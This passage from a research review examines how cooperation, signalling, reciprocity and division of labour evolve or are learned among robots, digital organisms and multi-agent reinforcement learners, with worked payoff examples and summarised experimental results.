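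No population of clones under colony selection changed its code in the last 200 generations. In a population with the poison code, a robot that started to light up near food would have driven its colony-mates away from the food, and a robot that started to approach blue light would have gone to the poison. Switching to the better code would therefore have lowered the population's performance at first. Four populations in other treatments switched from signalling poison to signalling food, three of them clones under individual selection and one made up of unrelated robots under colony selection. Switching would have reduced performance less in those treatments because the poison code was weaker. Robots there lit up about 18% and 24% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82% for clones under colony selection.

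Unrelated robots under individual selection evolved to emit blue light when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20 populations, robots still tended to approach blue light, even though others used it this way. Floreano and colleagues think that the attraction evolved first. Early robots lit up at random, and since they gathered near food, most of the blue light was there too, so approaching it was a good way to find food. Once robots did this, one that lit up elsewhere could draw its competitors away. In a separate experiment, robots that had to emit light at random did evolve to approach it. The attraction among the deceived robots also weakened over the last 200 generations but did not disappear.

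The experiment is strong evidence that communication isn't sufficient for cooperation, since adding a channel left the unrelated robots under individual selection worse off. Helpful signalling evolved only where another condition already favoured helping colony-mates. But the experiment doesn't rule out honest signalling between unrelated agents, because the robots couldn't recognise individuals and so couldn't ignore those that had signalled deceptively or reward those that had signalled honestly. Floreano and colleagues suggest that reciprocity and reputation may support communication between people even when it puts the signaller at a disadvantage.

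### What agents can use a channel for

Agents can use a communication channel to share information, coordinate actions, pass on reputations, make promises, or otherwise influence one another. Cooperation depends on some of these uses much more than on others.

The robots shared information through food signals, which made an already successful group more successful. But Williams found that additional information could harm a tribe's performance. Influence is even less closely tied to cooperation than information sharing is, because the robots that lured others away from food also influenced them.

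Reputation matters more, since indirect reciprocity depends on it, but a public record can replace messages, as in Geng and colleagues' models. If agents instead had to rely on what others told them, a defector would gain by claiming to have helped, and the model would need some safeguard against false reports.

A communication channel seems hardest to replace when agents must coordinate. Suppose two identical agents do well only if one cleans while the other picks apples. If each chooses at random, they end up in different jobs half the time. If one can announce its choice and the other takes the remaining job, they can succeed every time. But a visible difference between them or a fixed assignment of jobs would work just as well.

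Whether promises help depends on the game. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains, they are free to send, don't bind the sender, and can't be checked. Such messages always allow what *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to anything and the agents ignore them. No agent gains by attending to meaningless messages or by sending meaningful ones to agents that ignore them, so agents can stay in that equilibrium, much like the agents in Blythe and Scott-Phillips's simulation that began with neither half of a signalling system.

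Even in the stag hunt, where a hunter whose promise to wait is believed does best to keep it, the promise doesn't show that the sender intends to wait. A hunter who plans to go after smaller game also gains by making the promise, because that hunter gets 3 if the other waits and 1 if not. The promise can still help if each hunter expects the other to believe it. It can't help in a single donation game, where defecting is always better for the sender.

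### Promises as passwords

Cheap talk can affect cooperation in the donation game if agents use it to decide whom to help. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) modelled agents that could send a signal before playing. Each agent had one of eight strategies, which specified whether it signalled, whether it helped partners that signalled, and whether it helped partners that did not. Agents usually copied more successful neighbours but sometimes explored by adopting a random strategy. All strategies had a small reasoning cost except two: always signalling and helping, and always staying silent and defecting.

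Suppose being helped adds b = 5 to an agent's payoff, helping subtracts c = 1, and reasoning subtracts 0.1. In a population of silent defectors, an agent that signals and helps only other signallers loses only 0.1, because it never helps a defector. When two such agents meet, each gets 3.9, so they spread once they have neighbours like themselves.

Agents that signal and help everyone then replace them, since they get 4 from each other and lose nothing to reasoning. This removes the protection against cheats. The next strategy to spread stays silent, exploits signallers and helps others that stay silent, so silence becomes a competing way to recognise whom to help. Silent defectors can exploit these agents, and the cycle starts again.

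When any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed completely without exploration (random updates) and rose only slightly with it. On networks where agents had about four neighbours, signalling agents could form clusters, and cooperation was highest when about one update in a thousand was random. The signal was therefore not enough without some assortment.

The researchers did not run the model without a channel, so they couldn't measure how much the signal added to the effect of the network. This matters because they only considered cases where b was more than four times c, and help had spread on Hammond and Axelrod's grid without tags when b was three times c. There is some indirect evidence that the signal mattered, though, because strategies that responded to it died out when the reasoning cost was high, and cooperation remained low.

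### Learners with a free channel

Experiments with deep reinforcement learning, in which agents learn using large neural networks, had already tested how well selfish agents use cheap talk. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own values for the items and couldn't see its partner's. The agents took turns making proposals until one accepted the other's latest offer, and both got nothing if they ran out of turns. The researchers varied the number of turns between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit one agent could wait until the last moment and make a lopsided offer.

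Selfish agents learned from the value of their own share, and prosocial agents learned from the combined value of both shares. In some versions, the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In others, they could exchange strings of symbols that had no built-in meaning and were not binding (cheap talk). The table gives the total reward as a fraction of the maximum, averaged over 20 training runs.

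| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents did no better with the symbols than without communication. Their messages mostly repeated one symbol, and one agent or the other took everything, at random. With visible proposals alone, however, they learned to divide the items fairly. Prosocial agents used the symbols effectively, with one becoming the speaker and the other the listener. The researchers could recover the speaker's hidden values from its messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance.

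Cao and colleagues conclude that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, which would reverse Catnee's conjecture. Their results support this for a single negotiation, but the researchers suspect that repeated games would give selfish agents a reason to be truthful, because a partner could punish lies later. Prosocial agents achieved 95% of the maximum without a communication channel, so the symbols only improved on cooperation that their shared reward had already produced.

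Another experiment suggests that other information can replace messages. The researchers trained one agent with ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. Prosocial agents developed a useful language in only one version, where five of the partners were prosocial and the agent could not tell its partners apart. When agents could identify their partners, they may have used identity to work out who was prosocial and ignored the messages.

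Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get self-interested learners to communicate by rewarding them for influencing others. The reward measures how much one agent's action changes the probabilities of another's actions. Suppose B cleans with probability 0.9 if A stays still and 0.1 if A moves, and A is equally likely to do either. On average, B cleans half the time. A's influence is the difference between B's probabilities given A's action and B's average probabilities, measured by KL divergence. It is 0.37 whichever action A takes, and would be 0 if B ignored A.

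In Cleanup and Harvest, giving some agents this influence reward raised the group's total reward. Agents in a comparison group could see what the others were doing, even outside their normal view, but got no reward for influence. They did better than ordinary learners but eventually worse than the groups with influence rewards. In one run of Cleanup, the agent with the influence reward moved only when going after an apple. Its movement signalled to a neighbour that there was an apple beyond the neighbour's view, much as Quinn's robots signalled by moving.

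The researchers then gave all agents a separate channel for symbols. Agents whose messages were trained only on the game's reward did worse for most of the training than agents that were also rewarded for influence. In Cleanup, training the messages on influence alone gave the best results. The channel was the same in each case, so the difference came from the incentive to use it.

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages must be useful to the listener to influence it, because a listener that learns from its own reward can ignore messages that don't help it. The deceived robots are a counterexample, at least in the short run, because they kept following blue light for many generations after it became misleading. A learner may adjust faster than an evolving population, but it could still follow misleading signals for a while if they had been reliable before.

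### Cooperation with the channel removed

Waibel and colleagues' results with cloned robots had already refuted the strict version of the conjecture, that communication is always necessary. Geng and colleagues' learners had neither messages nor kinship, and their results show that communication isn't necessary even among unrelated peers, the case Catnee had in mind.

One could save the conjecture by counting any behaviour that others respond to as communication, but it would then require little more than that agents can observe what others do. This broad definition is reasonable, since Quinn's robots signalled using only their wheels, and refusing to help a partner that has just defected could also count as a message. Even under this definition, the cloned robots would not need communication, because their sharing benefited their relatives whether or not anyone responded to it.

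There is much less evidence that removing a communication channel ends cooperation. Disabling the blue lights on Floreano and colleagues' robots reduced performance in three treatments, though the robots still foraged well, and improved it in the fourth. Removing the symbols from Cao and colleagues' prosocial agents lowered their score by only four percentage points.

Language models show a larger effect. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models with strongly conflicting goals divided shared resources. They achieved 18.0% of the best joint result in silence and 63.2% with conversation. The paper also cites an experiment by Madmoun in which cooperation in a stag hunt was 0% without communication and 48.3% when agents could send a single word. In both cases, the agents already knew a human language and didn't have to invent signals. Both games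 also involved a serious coordination problem, because agents in the resource game got nothing if their combined requests exceeded the supply, and a stag hunter gets nothing if its partner doesn't join the hunt.

Communication is thus most likely to be a condition for cooperation when agents would all gain by coordinating but can't tell what the others will do. Quinn's task may be another example, because two identical robots had to choose a leader. He couldn't test this by removing their signals, because that would also have removed the sensors they needed to stay together. If he had built one robot to lead and the other to follow, they would probably not have needed the signals.

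## Specialisation and mutual dependence

Quinn's identical robots had to settle which would lead, and many other tasks also go better when agents take different jobs. Catnee thought the benefit of living in a group usually comes from such specialisation. If so, agents might cooperate because they have become specialists who depend on each other. But an agent that gives up half its tasks takes a risk unless another agent already does them and shares the results, so cooperation may have to exist before specialisation can.

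### When dividing tasks pays

Suppose two agents each have 1 unit of effort to spend on making two goods, and x units of effort spent on a good produce x^a units of it. If each agent specialises in a different good, the pair makes 1 unit of each good whatever a is. If both agents are generalists, each spends 0.5 units of effort on each good. When a = 2, each generalist makes 0.25 units of each good, so the pair makes 0.5 units of each. When a = 0.5, each generalist makes about 0.71 units of each good, so the pair makes about 1.41 units of each.

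Specialists produce more than generalists when returns accelerate, meaning that doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the output. This can happen because a task takes a lot of effort to start or because two tasks interfere with each other. In cyanobacteria, for example, the oxygen from photosynthesis breaks down the enzymes that fix nitrogen, so one cell can't easily do both.

Producing more doesn't give the specialists a reason to share. Suppose each agent needs both goods, and its payoff is the amount it has of one multiplied by the amount it has of the other. With a = 2, a self-sufficient generalist gets 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. Two specialists that swap half of their output get 0.25 each, four times as much. But a specialist that accepts its partner's half and gives nothing gets 1 × 0.5, or 0.5, which is twice what it would get by swapping. Its partner gets 0, which is less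 than if it had never specialised.

Dependence can make reciprocity a little easier. If the agents meet repeatedly and go back to being generalists after one of them cheats, swapping is the better choice when the discount factor γ is above 0.57. If they have lost the ability to do the other task, cheating leaves both with nothing from then on, and γ needs only to be above 0.5.

### Sharing with neighbours

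In 2020, Yanni and colleagues found that division of labour can evolve without accelerating returns in groups where each cell shares only with its direct neighbours, as in a filament. Biologists had long thought such returns were necessary. Cooper, Frost and colleagues, in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, explain when and why this exception arises. They model groups of clones in which some cells reproduce less and help others to survive. A cell's fitness is its chance of survival multiplied by its number of offspring, and the group's fitness is the sum of its cells' fitnesses.

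In a chain of cells with linear returns, for example, if every cell spends half its effort on helping and half on reproduction, each has a fitness of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and two cells contribute 0.5. If full-time helpers and full-time reproductives alternate along the chain instead, each helper passes on a fraction λ of the help it produces, half to each neighbour. Helpers have no offspring, but a reproductive spends 1 on offspring and receives λ/2 from each side, so a helper and a reproductive together contribute λ. This is more than two generalists contribute if λ is above one half, the same condition that Cooper and colleagues derive. If helping has diminishing returns, with a = 0.5, full-time specialists outdo the best generalists only when λ is above about 0.77.

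The group gains in this example because help goes to the cells that can turn it into the most offspring, although no cell has become better at its task. Cooper and colleagues find that the group always gains some efficiency in this way when neighbour-only sharing favours division of labour. They also show that division of labour can be favoured with linear returns even when every cell shares with all the others, if λ is above (n − 1)/n, or 0.9 for ten cells. Above that threshold, an average group member gets more from the help than the helper keeps.

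In a branching group, a cell's position can favour either reproduction or helping. A cell with three neighbours gets more help than a cell with two, so it loses more by reproducing less. Cells with more neighbours therefore specialise in reproduction and the others in helping, even if cells share only a little.

All these results assume that cells coordinate their roles. If roles in the chain are random, on average half the cells are reproductives and half of each reproductive's neighbours are helpers. Two cells then contribute λ/2, which is never more than the generalists' 0.5. Cooper and colleagues prove that random roles fail in any group structure unless returns accelerate. When returns to helping accelerate with a = 2, two generalists contribute only about 0.3, so even random specialists can beat them.

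This creates a problem of timing, because the means of coordination has to exist before division of labour or evolve along with it. Some cyanobacteria use signals between cells to determine which ones fix nitrogen. Cooper and colleagues suggest that accelerating returns may have favoured division of labour first, with the signals evolving later. An existing cue, such as a cell's number of neighbours, could also coordinate the cells without any signal.

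Agents can divide work better when each communicates with only some of the others. Arcuri and Lanchier (2016), in *Stochastic spatial model for the division of labor in social insects*, modelled insects that either switched between two tasks on their own or took the task that a random neighbour in a communication network wasn't doing. When insects rarely switched on their own, the colony divided its work poorly without communication and better when every insect could communicate with every other. It did best when the network had two halves of equal size, with links only between the halves, because each half could then settle on one task.

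### The cost of switching

Another reason to specialise, given by Adam Smith, is that workers lose time when they change tasks. Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, tested this with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Goldsby (2011) describes the experiments in detail in *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms*. Each colony was a group of clones on a small grid. The clones collected resources by solving nine types of logic problem, each with its own limited resource, and the colony reproduced once it had 500 units in total. Changing to a different type of problem took a program 0, 25 or 50 processing cycles.

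Goldsby measured specialisation by mutual information, which is how much knowing which program did a task tells you about which task it was. It is 0 if every program does the same mix of tasks. The table gives averages over 50 runs, including runs with different resource requirements and a second environment, where programs earned resources by adopting one of 25 numbered roles.

| Environment | No switching cost | 25 cycles | 50 cycles |
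|---|---|---|---|
| Nine problems, 250 units to reproduce | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Nine problems, 500 units | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| Nine problems, 1,000 units | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 25 roles, 1,000 units | 1.85 | 2.50 | 2.61 |

Colonies that needed 500 units solved five or six types of problem whatever the switching cost, so the cost affected how they distributed the work but not how many types they solved. Colonies that needed 1,000 units specialised even without a switching cost. Only 900 units were available at the start, so these colonies had to gather new resources as they flowed in, which was faster when they worked on every type of problem at once. In that environment, only the difference between no switching cost and a cost of 50 cycles was statistically significant.

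To find out how the programs coordinated, Goldsby took the best colony from each run at the highest cost and disabled some of its instructions. In the nine-problem environment, the median score fell from 1.05 to 0 when the programs couldn't use messages, but didn't fall when they couldn't sense their location. In the 25-role environment, it fell from 2.39 to 0 without location, but didn't fall without messages. In one of these colonies, each program added its column number to five times its row number and adopted the result as its role, so no two programs chose the same one.

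The scores fell to 0 because the disabled colonies, which had evolved to rely on one means of coordination, couldn't collect enough resources to reproduce in the time allowed.

Many programs also came to rely on each other. Goldsby and colleagues report that, under high switching costs, individuals often lost the ability to perform tasks alone. The BEACON Center describes how some programs solved simple problems and sent the answers to another, which combined them to solve a harder one. This is prosocial behaviour, but the experimenters had aligned the programs' interests before specialisation evolved. The programs were clones, and their colony reproduced according to its total resources, so no program had a reason to withhold an answer.

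Penalties for switching tasks also matter in response threshold models, where a worker starts a task once the need for it exceeds the worker's threshold. In *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, specialists evolved from identical workers when switching tasks wasted the colony's time. They could also evolve without a direct benefit from specialising, if selection strongly favoured an uneven distribution of workers over tasks. But *Evolving division of labor in a response threshold model* (2023) argues that the model explains much less than it seems to if specialists appear only when the modeller adds a penalty for switching.

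### Roles when members differ

Experiments with clones can't test whether agents with competing interests would take on different roles. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) describes how an individual may benefit most from one task while its group needs it to do another. Goldsby's dissertation includes experiments on groups whose members had different genomes. In one, individual selection favoured leaders, while group-level selection favoured groups with one leader and 24 followers. Group-level selection was enough to produce groups with few leaders, even when leading brought a large individual reward.

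In another experiment, Goldsby selected for groups whose members filled a target number of different roles, from 2 to 20. Most groups evolved about the target number. Without selection among groups, the average group failed to maintain several roles, and even the best had only about seven. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because selection among groups directly rewarded having the target number of roles.

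Individual selection can maintain different roles if each role does better as it becomes rarer. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and a pair succeeds only if it has one leader and one follower. In a successful pair, the leader gets 5 and the follower gets 1, but a leader always loses 2, whether or not the pair succeeds. If half the population leads, leaders average 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 and followers average 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. At any other split, the rarer role does better. Goldsby's simulation with these values also settled at equal numbers.

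Neither role requires concern for the group, and neither is a sacrifice at this balance. But half of the pairs still fail because both partners have the same role. If every pair had one leader and one follower, the average payoff would be 2 instead of 0.5. Individual selection maintains both roles here but gives agents no way to decide who takes which.

### Robots on a slope

Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, tested when splitting a job into stages is beneficial. They took the idea from leafcutter ants, some of which drop leaves from a tree while others carry them home. Four simulated robots had to bring items from the top of a slope to a nest below. The robots climbed the slope at a tenth of their flat-ground speed, but an item dropped on the slope slid down to a cache (a temporary store) in a few seconds.

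The researchers first assigned each robot permanently to one of three ready-made behaviours. Droppers stayed at the top and pushed items down, collectors carried items from the cache to the nest, and generalists did the whole journey. Two droppers and two collectors made the best team on the slope, delivering 144 items in 5,000 seconds. In a flat arena of the same size, the best team had four generalists and delivered 120. Splitting the job improved delivery only on the slope, where it saved the robots a slow climb and let gravity carry the items.

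In a second experiment, the robots began with a few basic actions, such as moving towards or away from a light, walking at random, and picking up or dropping an item. The researchers evolved 22 separate populations for 2,000 generations. In 13 of them, most items passed from one robot to another on the way to the nest, and no population that reached a high level of these transfers went back to generalist foraging. The best evolved team delivered 135 items, not significantly fewer than the best team with ready-made behaviours delivered. In a flat arena, none of the populations evolved to split the task.

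The evolved robots had no fixed roles and couldn't signal, but they divided the work by responding to what they found in the cache. A robot heading uphill picked up an item if there was one in the cache, and otherwise went on to the source. More robots became collectors when the cache filled up, and more became droppers when it emptied.

The researchers used teams of four cloned robots and selected teams by their total deliveries, because earlier work had found this combination the most efficient for tasks that require coordination. If robots had been scored on individual deliveries, a permanent dropper would have received nothing, since it never took an item to the nest. The comparison between the slope and the flat arena therefore shows what makes specialisation beneficial for robots that already share an interest, but it doesn't show that specialisation could create that shared interest.

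### Learning from an evolved perception

Insect workers balance the colony's tasks although none can observe the whole colony. The 2025 preprint *Evolution of objectives can enable prosocial behaviour without social awareness* proposes an explanation. In its model, workers adjust their behaviour during their lives by simple learning, using only local information. Evolution changes their perception function, which determines how they perceive sensory input and so what they learn to pursue. The preprint presents simulations and a mathematical proof that prosocial behaviour evolves under these assumptions.

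In the public goods game, an agent can learn to contribute without knowing that other agents exist if it perceives its return as larger than it is. In the earlier example with five agents and M = 3, an agent gets back 0.6 of each unit it contributes. If it perceives this return as twice as large, it appears to get back 1.2, and an ordinary learner will contribute. Wang and colleagues' evolved reward networks had a similar effect in Cleanup, but they needed information on how well every other player was doing.

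However, the agent that misperceives its return still loses 0.4 on every unit. The misperception can spread if evolution copies perceptions according to the colony's total payoff, but not if it copies them according to each agent's own payoff and agents meet at random. So learners need social awareness less than they need a process that passes the group's gains on to the perceptions that produced them. In an insect colony, kinship provides that process.

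Distorted perceptions may evolve in less closely knit populations. *Perceptual rationality* models a public good in a well-mixed population, where individuals' perception of its cost, its benefit or both can evolve. When only one of these perceptions could evolve, individuals became too optimistic about the public good, and cooperation and payoffs were higher than when both could evolve. But individuals also became more sociable, and that too could have raised cooperation.

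### Trade between learners

Agents that learn only from their own reward can also come to depend on each other through trade. Economics textbooks present traders who already know how to trade. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such agents could learn to do so. In a simulated world called Fruit Market, agents could produce, exchange and eat fruit. They differed in what they were good at producing and what they liked to eat.

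The agents did not learn to trade when they could only drop an item or give it away. Giving earns an agent nothing until others have learned to give something back, and the others have the same problem. The agents consistently learned to trade when the researchers added an automatic exchange, which swapped two agents' goods simultaneously if their offers matched. The swap removes the temptation in the earlier example of two specialists, because an agent can no longer take its partner's half and keep all of its own. Binding proposals helped Cao and colleagues' selfish negotiators divide items fairly for much the same reason.

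Once trade was possible, prices largely moved as economists would predict when the researchers changed supply or demand. Some agents became merchants, a role nobody had designed, and bought fruit where it was cheap to sell where it was expensive. But the researchers had given the agents different abilities and tastes, and the automatic swap took the place of the property rights and social norms that support trade among people. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that this avoids the question of how such institutions arise, but say they couldn't have made progress otherwise with the learners available in 2022.

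Cleanup has no equivalent of the swap, because an agent that cleans the water can't deny apples to those who don't clean. According to Johanson and colleagues, a 2021 study by McKee and colleagues found that people cooperated in this game only when they could easily track who had contributed. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to cooperate whether or not they could identify each other. McKee and colleagues brought the agents' cooperation closer to people's by giving them a tendency towards competitive altruism, in which individuals compete to appear generous. Agents could always have specialised in cleaning, but they didn't until something else made cleaning worthwhile.

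When cleaning does emerge, the agents may not split into cleaners and eaters. Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more equally than earlier learners did. In Wang and colleagues' successful groups, returns in Cleanup were less equal, which could mean that some agents cleaned more while others ate. An agent that always cleans for the benefit of free-riders is also a specialist, so a clear division of roles is not evidence that the arrangement is fair or even stable.

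*Mutualism and division of labour* argues that division of labour among animals doesn't automatically benefit anyone and can arise spontaneously or through manipulation and coercion. *Age polyethism can emerge from social learning* (2025) describes a model in which social learning led workers to take on different tasks as they aged. These roles didn't necessarily make the colony as efficient as possible, and they broke down when resources became scarce.

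### Skill groups that share, then exploit

Cooperation doesn't require specialists, since Geng and colleagues' learners and the token-pushing robots cooperated without any. But specialisation might still create cooperation where there would otherwise be none, by making agents unable to survive without each other.

Edmonds's *The Emergence of Symbiotic Groups Resulting From Skill-Differentiation and Tags* simulates agents with this kind of dependence. Each agent had a fixed skill that let it gather only one of four kinds of food. It died if it ran out of any kind and reproduced when it had enough of all four. Each agent also had a tag, a number between 0 and 1 that others could see, and a tolerance. In every cycle it met six others at random. If it had a surplus of its food, it gave some to those whose tags differed from its own by less than its tolerance. Tags and tolerances could mutate.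 An agent with a tolerance of zero gave nothing to anyone, which avoids Roberts and Sherratt's objection to the earlier tag model.

Most models of cooperation assume that help is worth more to the recipient than to the giver. In Edmonds's simulation the difference comes from specialisation, since food loses 5% of its value when it changes hands. Suppose, as before, that an agent's payoff is the product of its two goods. One agent has 0.9 of the first good and 0.1 of the second, and its partner has the reverse. If the first agent gives away 0.1 of its plentiful good, its payoff falls by 0.01 and its partner's rises by 0.09, so the benefit b is nine times the cost c. If both agents had 0.5 of each good, the same gift would lower the giver's payoff by 0.05 and raise the partner's by 0.05. Specialisation can therefore turn a gift with no net benefit into one that relatedness or reciprocity could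 easily sustain, but the giver's payoff still falls.

Agents with similar tags formed groups that shared food, although each survived and reproduced according to its own supplies. More meetings per cycle allowed a larger population to live on the same resources, which suggests that sharing was effective. But the sharing didn't last. In the run that Edmonds describes in detail, agents were tolerant and shared widely at cycle 550. By cycle 650 the group's range of tags had narrowed, and one skill had become the most common. By cycle 750 the agents with that skill were taking food from the others and giving little back. Their tolerance continued to fall, the group eventually died out, and new groups formed elsewhere.

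Mutual dependence failed to prevent this because agents depended on other skill groups, not on their own generosity. If one gatherer stops giving, others with the same skill can keep its partners alive, so each skill group faces a public goods problem in which every member has an incentive to leave the giving to the rest. If there were only one gatherer of each food, an agent that stopped giving would soon starve the partners that fed it.

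Edmonds varied the number of meetings but not whether agents specialised, so the simulation can't show how much generalists would have shared. Specialisation made sharing worthwhile, but the tags still had to direct food towards other sharers. The groups collapsed when the tags stopped doing this, even though every agent still needed all four foods.

Biological models also suggest that specialisation usually develops where interests already overlap. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* (Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which specialists emerged when individuals had little conflict with their group. But some division of labour can evolve with less alignment. *Multi-level societies* gives the example of meerkats, which switch between sentinel and babysitter roles during their lives.

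*Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* distinguishes the direct benefits of living in a group from the benefits of helping kin. In its model, the direct benefits made individuals more likely to start dividing tasks that differed in their cost to the individual. Adding the kin benefits made division of labour more common and more stable. Division of labour also evolved more readily in harsh environments.

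## Getting from no cooperation to some

In most of the models described so far, an agent can become a cooperator in a single step, through a change in one gene or by choosing a different action. In a richer world, helping takes several abilities at once. An agent has to notice that its partner needs help, reach it, do something useful, and then go back to feeding itself. The complete strategy may be beneficial and stable once many agents follow it. But it has to evolve through partial versions, and if each of these leaves its carrier worse off, the complete version may never appear. Blythe and Scott-Phillips's agents had a similar problem when they started with neither half of a signalling system.

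### Robots that could free each other

Theory predicts that reciprocity should be widespread, but biologists have found fairly few clear cases outside humans. To find out why, André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, evolved simulated robots that searched for food in pairs. A neural network with 182 connection weights controlled each robot, and each item of food was worth 1 unit of fitness. Sometimes a robot got stuck and changed colour, so its partner could see that it needed help and no signal had to evolve. Stuck robots freed themselves at the same rate as mobile robots got stuck, so a robot without help spent about half its time unable to feed. A stuck robot got free five times faster if its partner came within 1 cm and stayed there, but the partner lost feeding time.

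The first robots had no memory. In ten runs of 500 generations, those paired with clones of themselves evolved to stop feeding and free a stuck partner. Robots paired with random members of the population became efficient foragers that hardly ever helped. Bumping into a stuck robot wasted time, so they evolved to keep away from it. This made them help less than they would have by accident. When the researchers made the partner invisible, their helping rate was more than six times higher.

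André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots a memory, an extra input showing how often the partner had freed them when they were stuck. Partners stayed together for a whole trial, so the robots didn't need to recognise anyone. In ten runs of 2,000 generations, they still helped no more than robots without memory, and how a partner had treated them did not affect how they treated it.

Perhaps the network couldn't produce reciprocity, or reciprocity wasn't advantageous in this world. To check, the researchers deliberately bred reciprocators by rewarding robots for helping when the memory input was high and penalising them for helping when it was low. After 1,500 generations they had an efficient robot, Reciprocator, that helped only partners with a good record. They also bred a Selfish robot that almost never helped and a Helper that always did. The table gives the average payoff of the robot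 on the left with each kind of partner.

| | With Selfish | With Helper | With Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| Reciprocator | 147 | 203 | 173 |

Two Reciprocators do much better than two Selfish robots, but a Reciprocator with a Selfish partner gets 147, less than the 152 it would get by being selfish. If one robot in ten is a Reciprocator and the rest are Selfish, Reciprocators average 149.6 and Selfish robots 152.8. If half are Reciprocators, Reciprocators average 160 and Selfish robots 156. Reciprocators do better than Selfish robots once they make up more than 27% of the population.

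Chance can carry a population past that point if reciprocators appear often enough. When André and Nolfi simulated evolution directly from the table, with each type one mutation away from the others, a population of 100 alternated between mostly Reciprocators and mostly Selfish robots. A population of 10,000 settled into a stable mix in which Reciprocators were the majority. Evolution never produced reciprocity in the robots unaided, but reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs where the researchers added about one Reciprocator per generation, which shows that the network could produce it and that it could spread.

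The ten evolved populations contained a few robots that helped more when their memory input was high, but these did badly. Some were so attracted to their partners that they neglected to eat, some collided with them and couldn't get away, and others were clumsy helpers. Further mutations could have corrected these faults, but selection didn't favour the corrections, because a better reciprocator gains only if its partner reciprocates too, and almost no partners did. Clones didn't have this problem, because a mutant's partner carried the same mutation, so any small improvement in helping benefited the mutant straight away.

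To estimate how far evolution would have had to go, the researchers bred efficient reciprocators that were as similar as possible to the Selfish robot. The 62 they obtained differed from it at 25 positions in the network on average. The nearest differed at 15, so evolving it from the Selfish robot would have taken at least 15 mutations. The search may have missed a closer one, but 15 is far more than the single mutation that game-theoretic models usually assume.

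In one of two attempts to make the transition easier, André and Nolfi started ten populations with the Helper to see whether robots that already helped everyone could evolve to be more selective. Among unrelated partners, selection quickly reduced helping before any selectivity appeared. This result is a reason not to assume that reciprocity can take over once kinship has started cooperation.

The other attempt tested Axelrod and Hamilton's proposal that when partners are only sometimes relatives, agents might evolve to help those who help them, because help could be evidence of kinship. For 1,000 generations, robots met clones half of the time and random partners otherwise, and for another 1,000 they met only unrelated partners. Reciprocity failed to evolve here too. Robots within a population had become too similar in how much they helped, so helping didn't distinguish relatives from strangers.

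They left a third route untested. André had proposed in an earlier model that reciprocity could begin where agents already cooperate a little for other reasons and the value of cooperating depends on how much the others cooperate. Suppose two robots benefit from moving a heavy object, and pushing achieves more when both push. A robot would benefit from pushing harder when its partner does, even if its partner never adjusted to it. Selection could improve this responsiveness step by step, which it couldn't do for the robots that freed each other. Such cases may explain why reciprocity exists in some animals.

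### From hunting alone to hunting together

A reciprocator risks helping a partner that gives nothing back. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by cheating a cooperator, but cooperation can be just as hard to start. In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016) put two simulated robots in an arena with nine stationary hares and nine stationary stags. A hare was worth 50 to the robot that caught it. A stag was worth 500 to each robot if both were close to it when it was caught, and nothing to a robot that caught it alone. Populations of 20 first evolved with only hares, which made them efficient solitary hunters. The researchers then added the stags and let evolution continue for 3,000 generations.

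Robots whose networks had hundreds of genes switched to hunting stags far less often than populations in which a single gene made the choice. When Bernard and colleagues simulated the single-gene version, all 30 populations switched. The payoffs alone would make the transition easy, because a shared stag is worth ten hares. If both take equally long to catch, a robot does better hunting stags once more than one in ten partners does.

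| Starting population | Change to the set-up | Partners | Runs out of 30 in which stags became common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare hunters | None | Unrelated | 1 (under 30% of prey) |
| Hare hunters | None | Clones | 6 (over 75%) |
| Random networks | None | Unrelated | 3 (about half or more) |
| Random networks | None | Clones | 12 (over half) |
| Hare hunters | A stag caught alone is worth 50 | Unrelated | 5 (over half) |
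| Hare hunters | 6 prey instead of 18 | Unrelated | 9 (over 30%) |
| Hare hunters | 30 prey instead of 18 | Unrelated | 0 |

Bernard and colleagues summarise the top two rows by saying that cooperation evolved in 3% of runs with unrelated partners and 20% of runs with related ones. The 3% is a single run, and even in that run the robots caught mostly hares.

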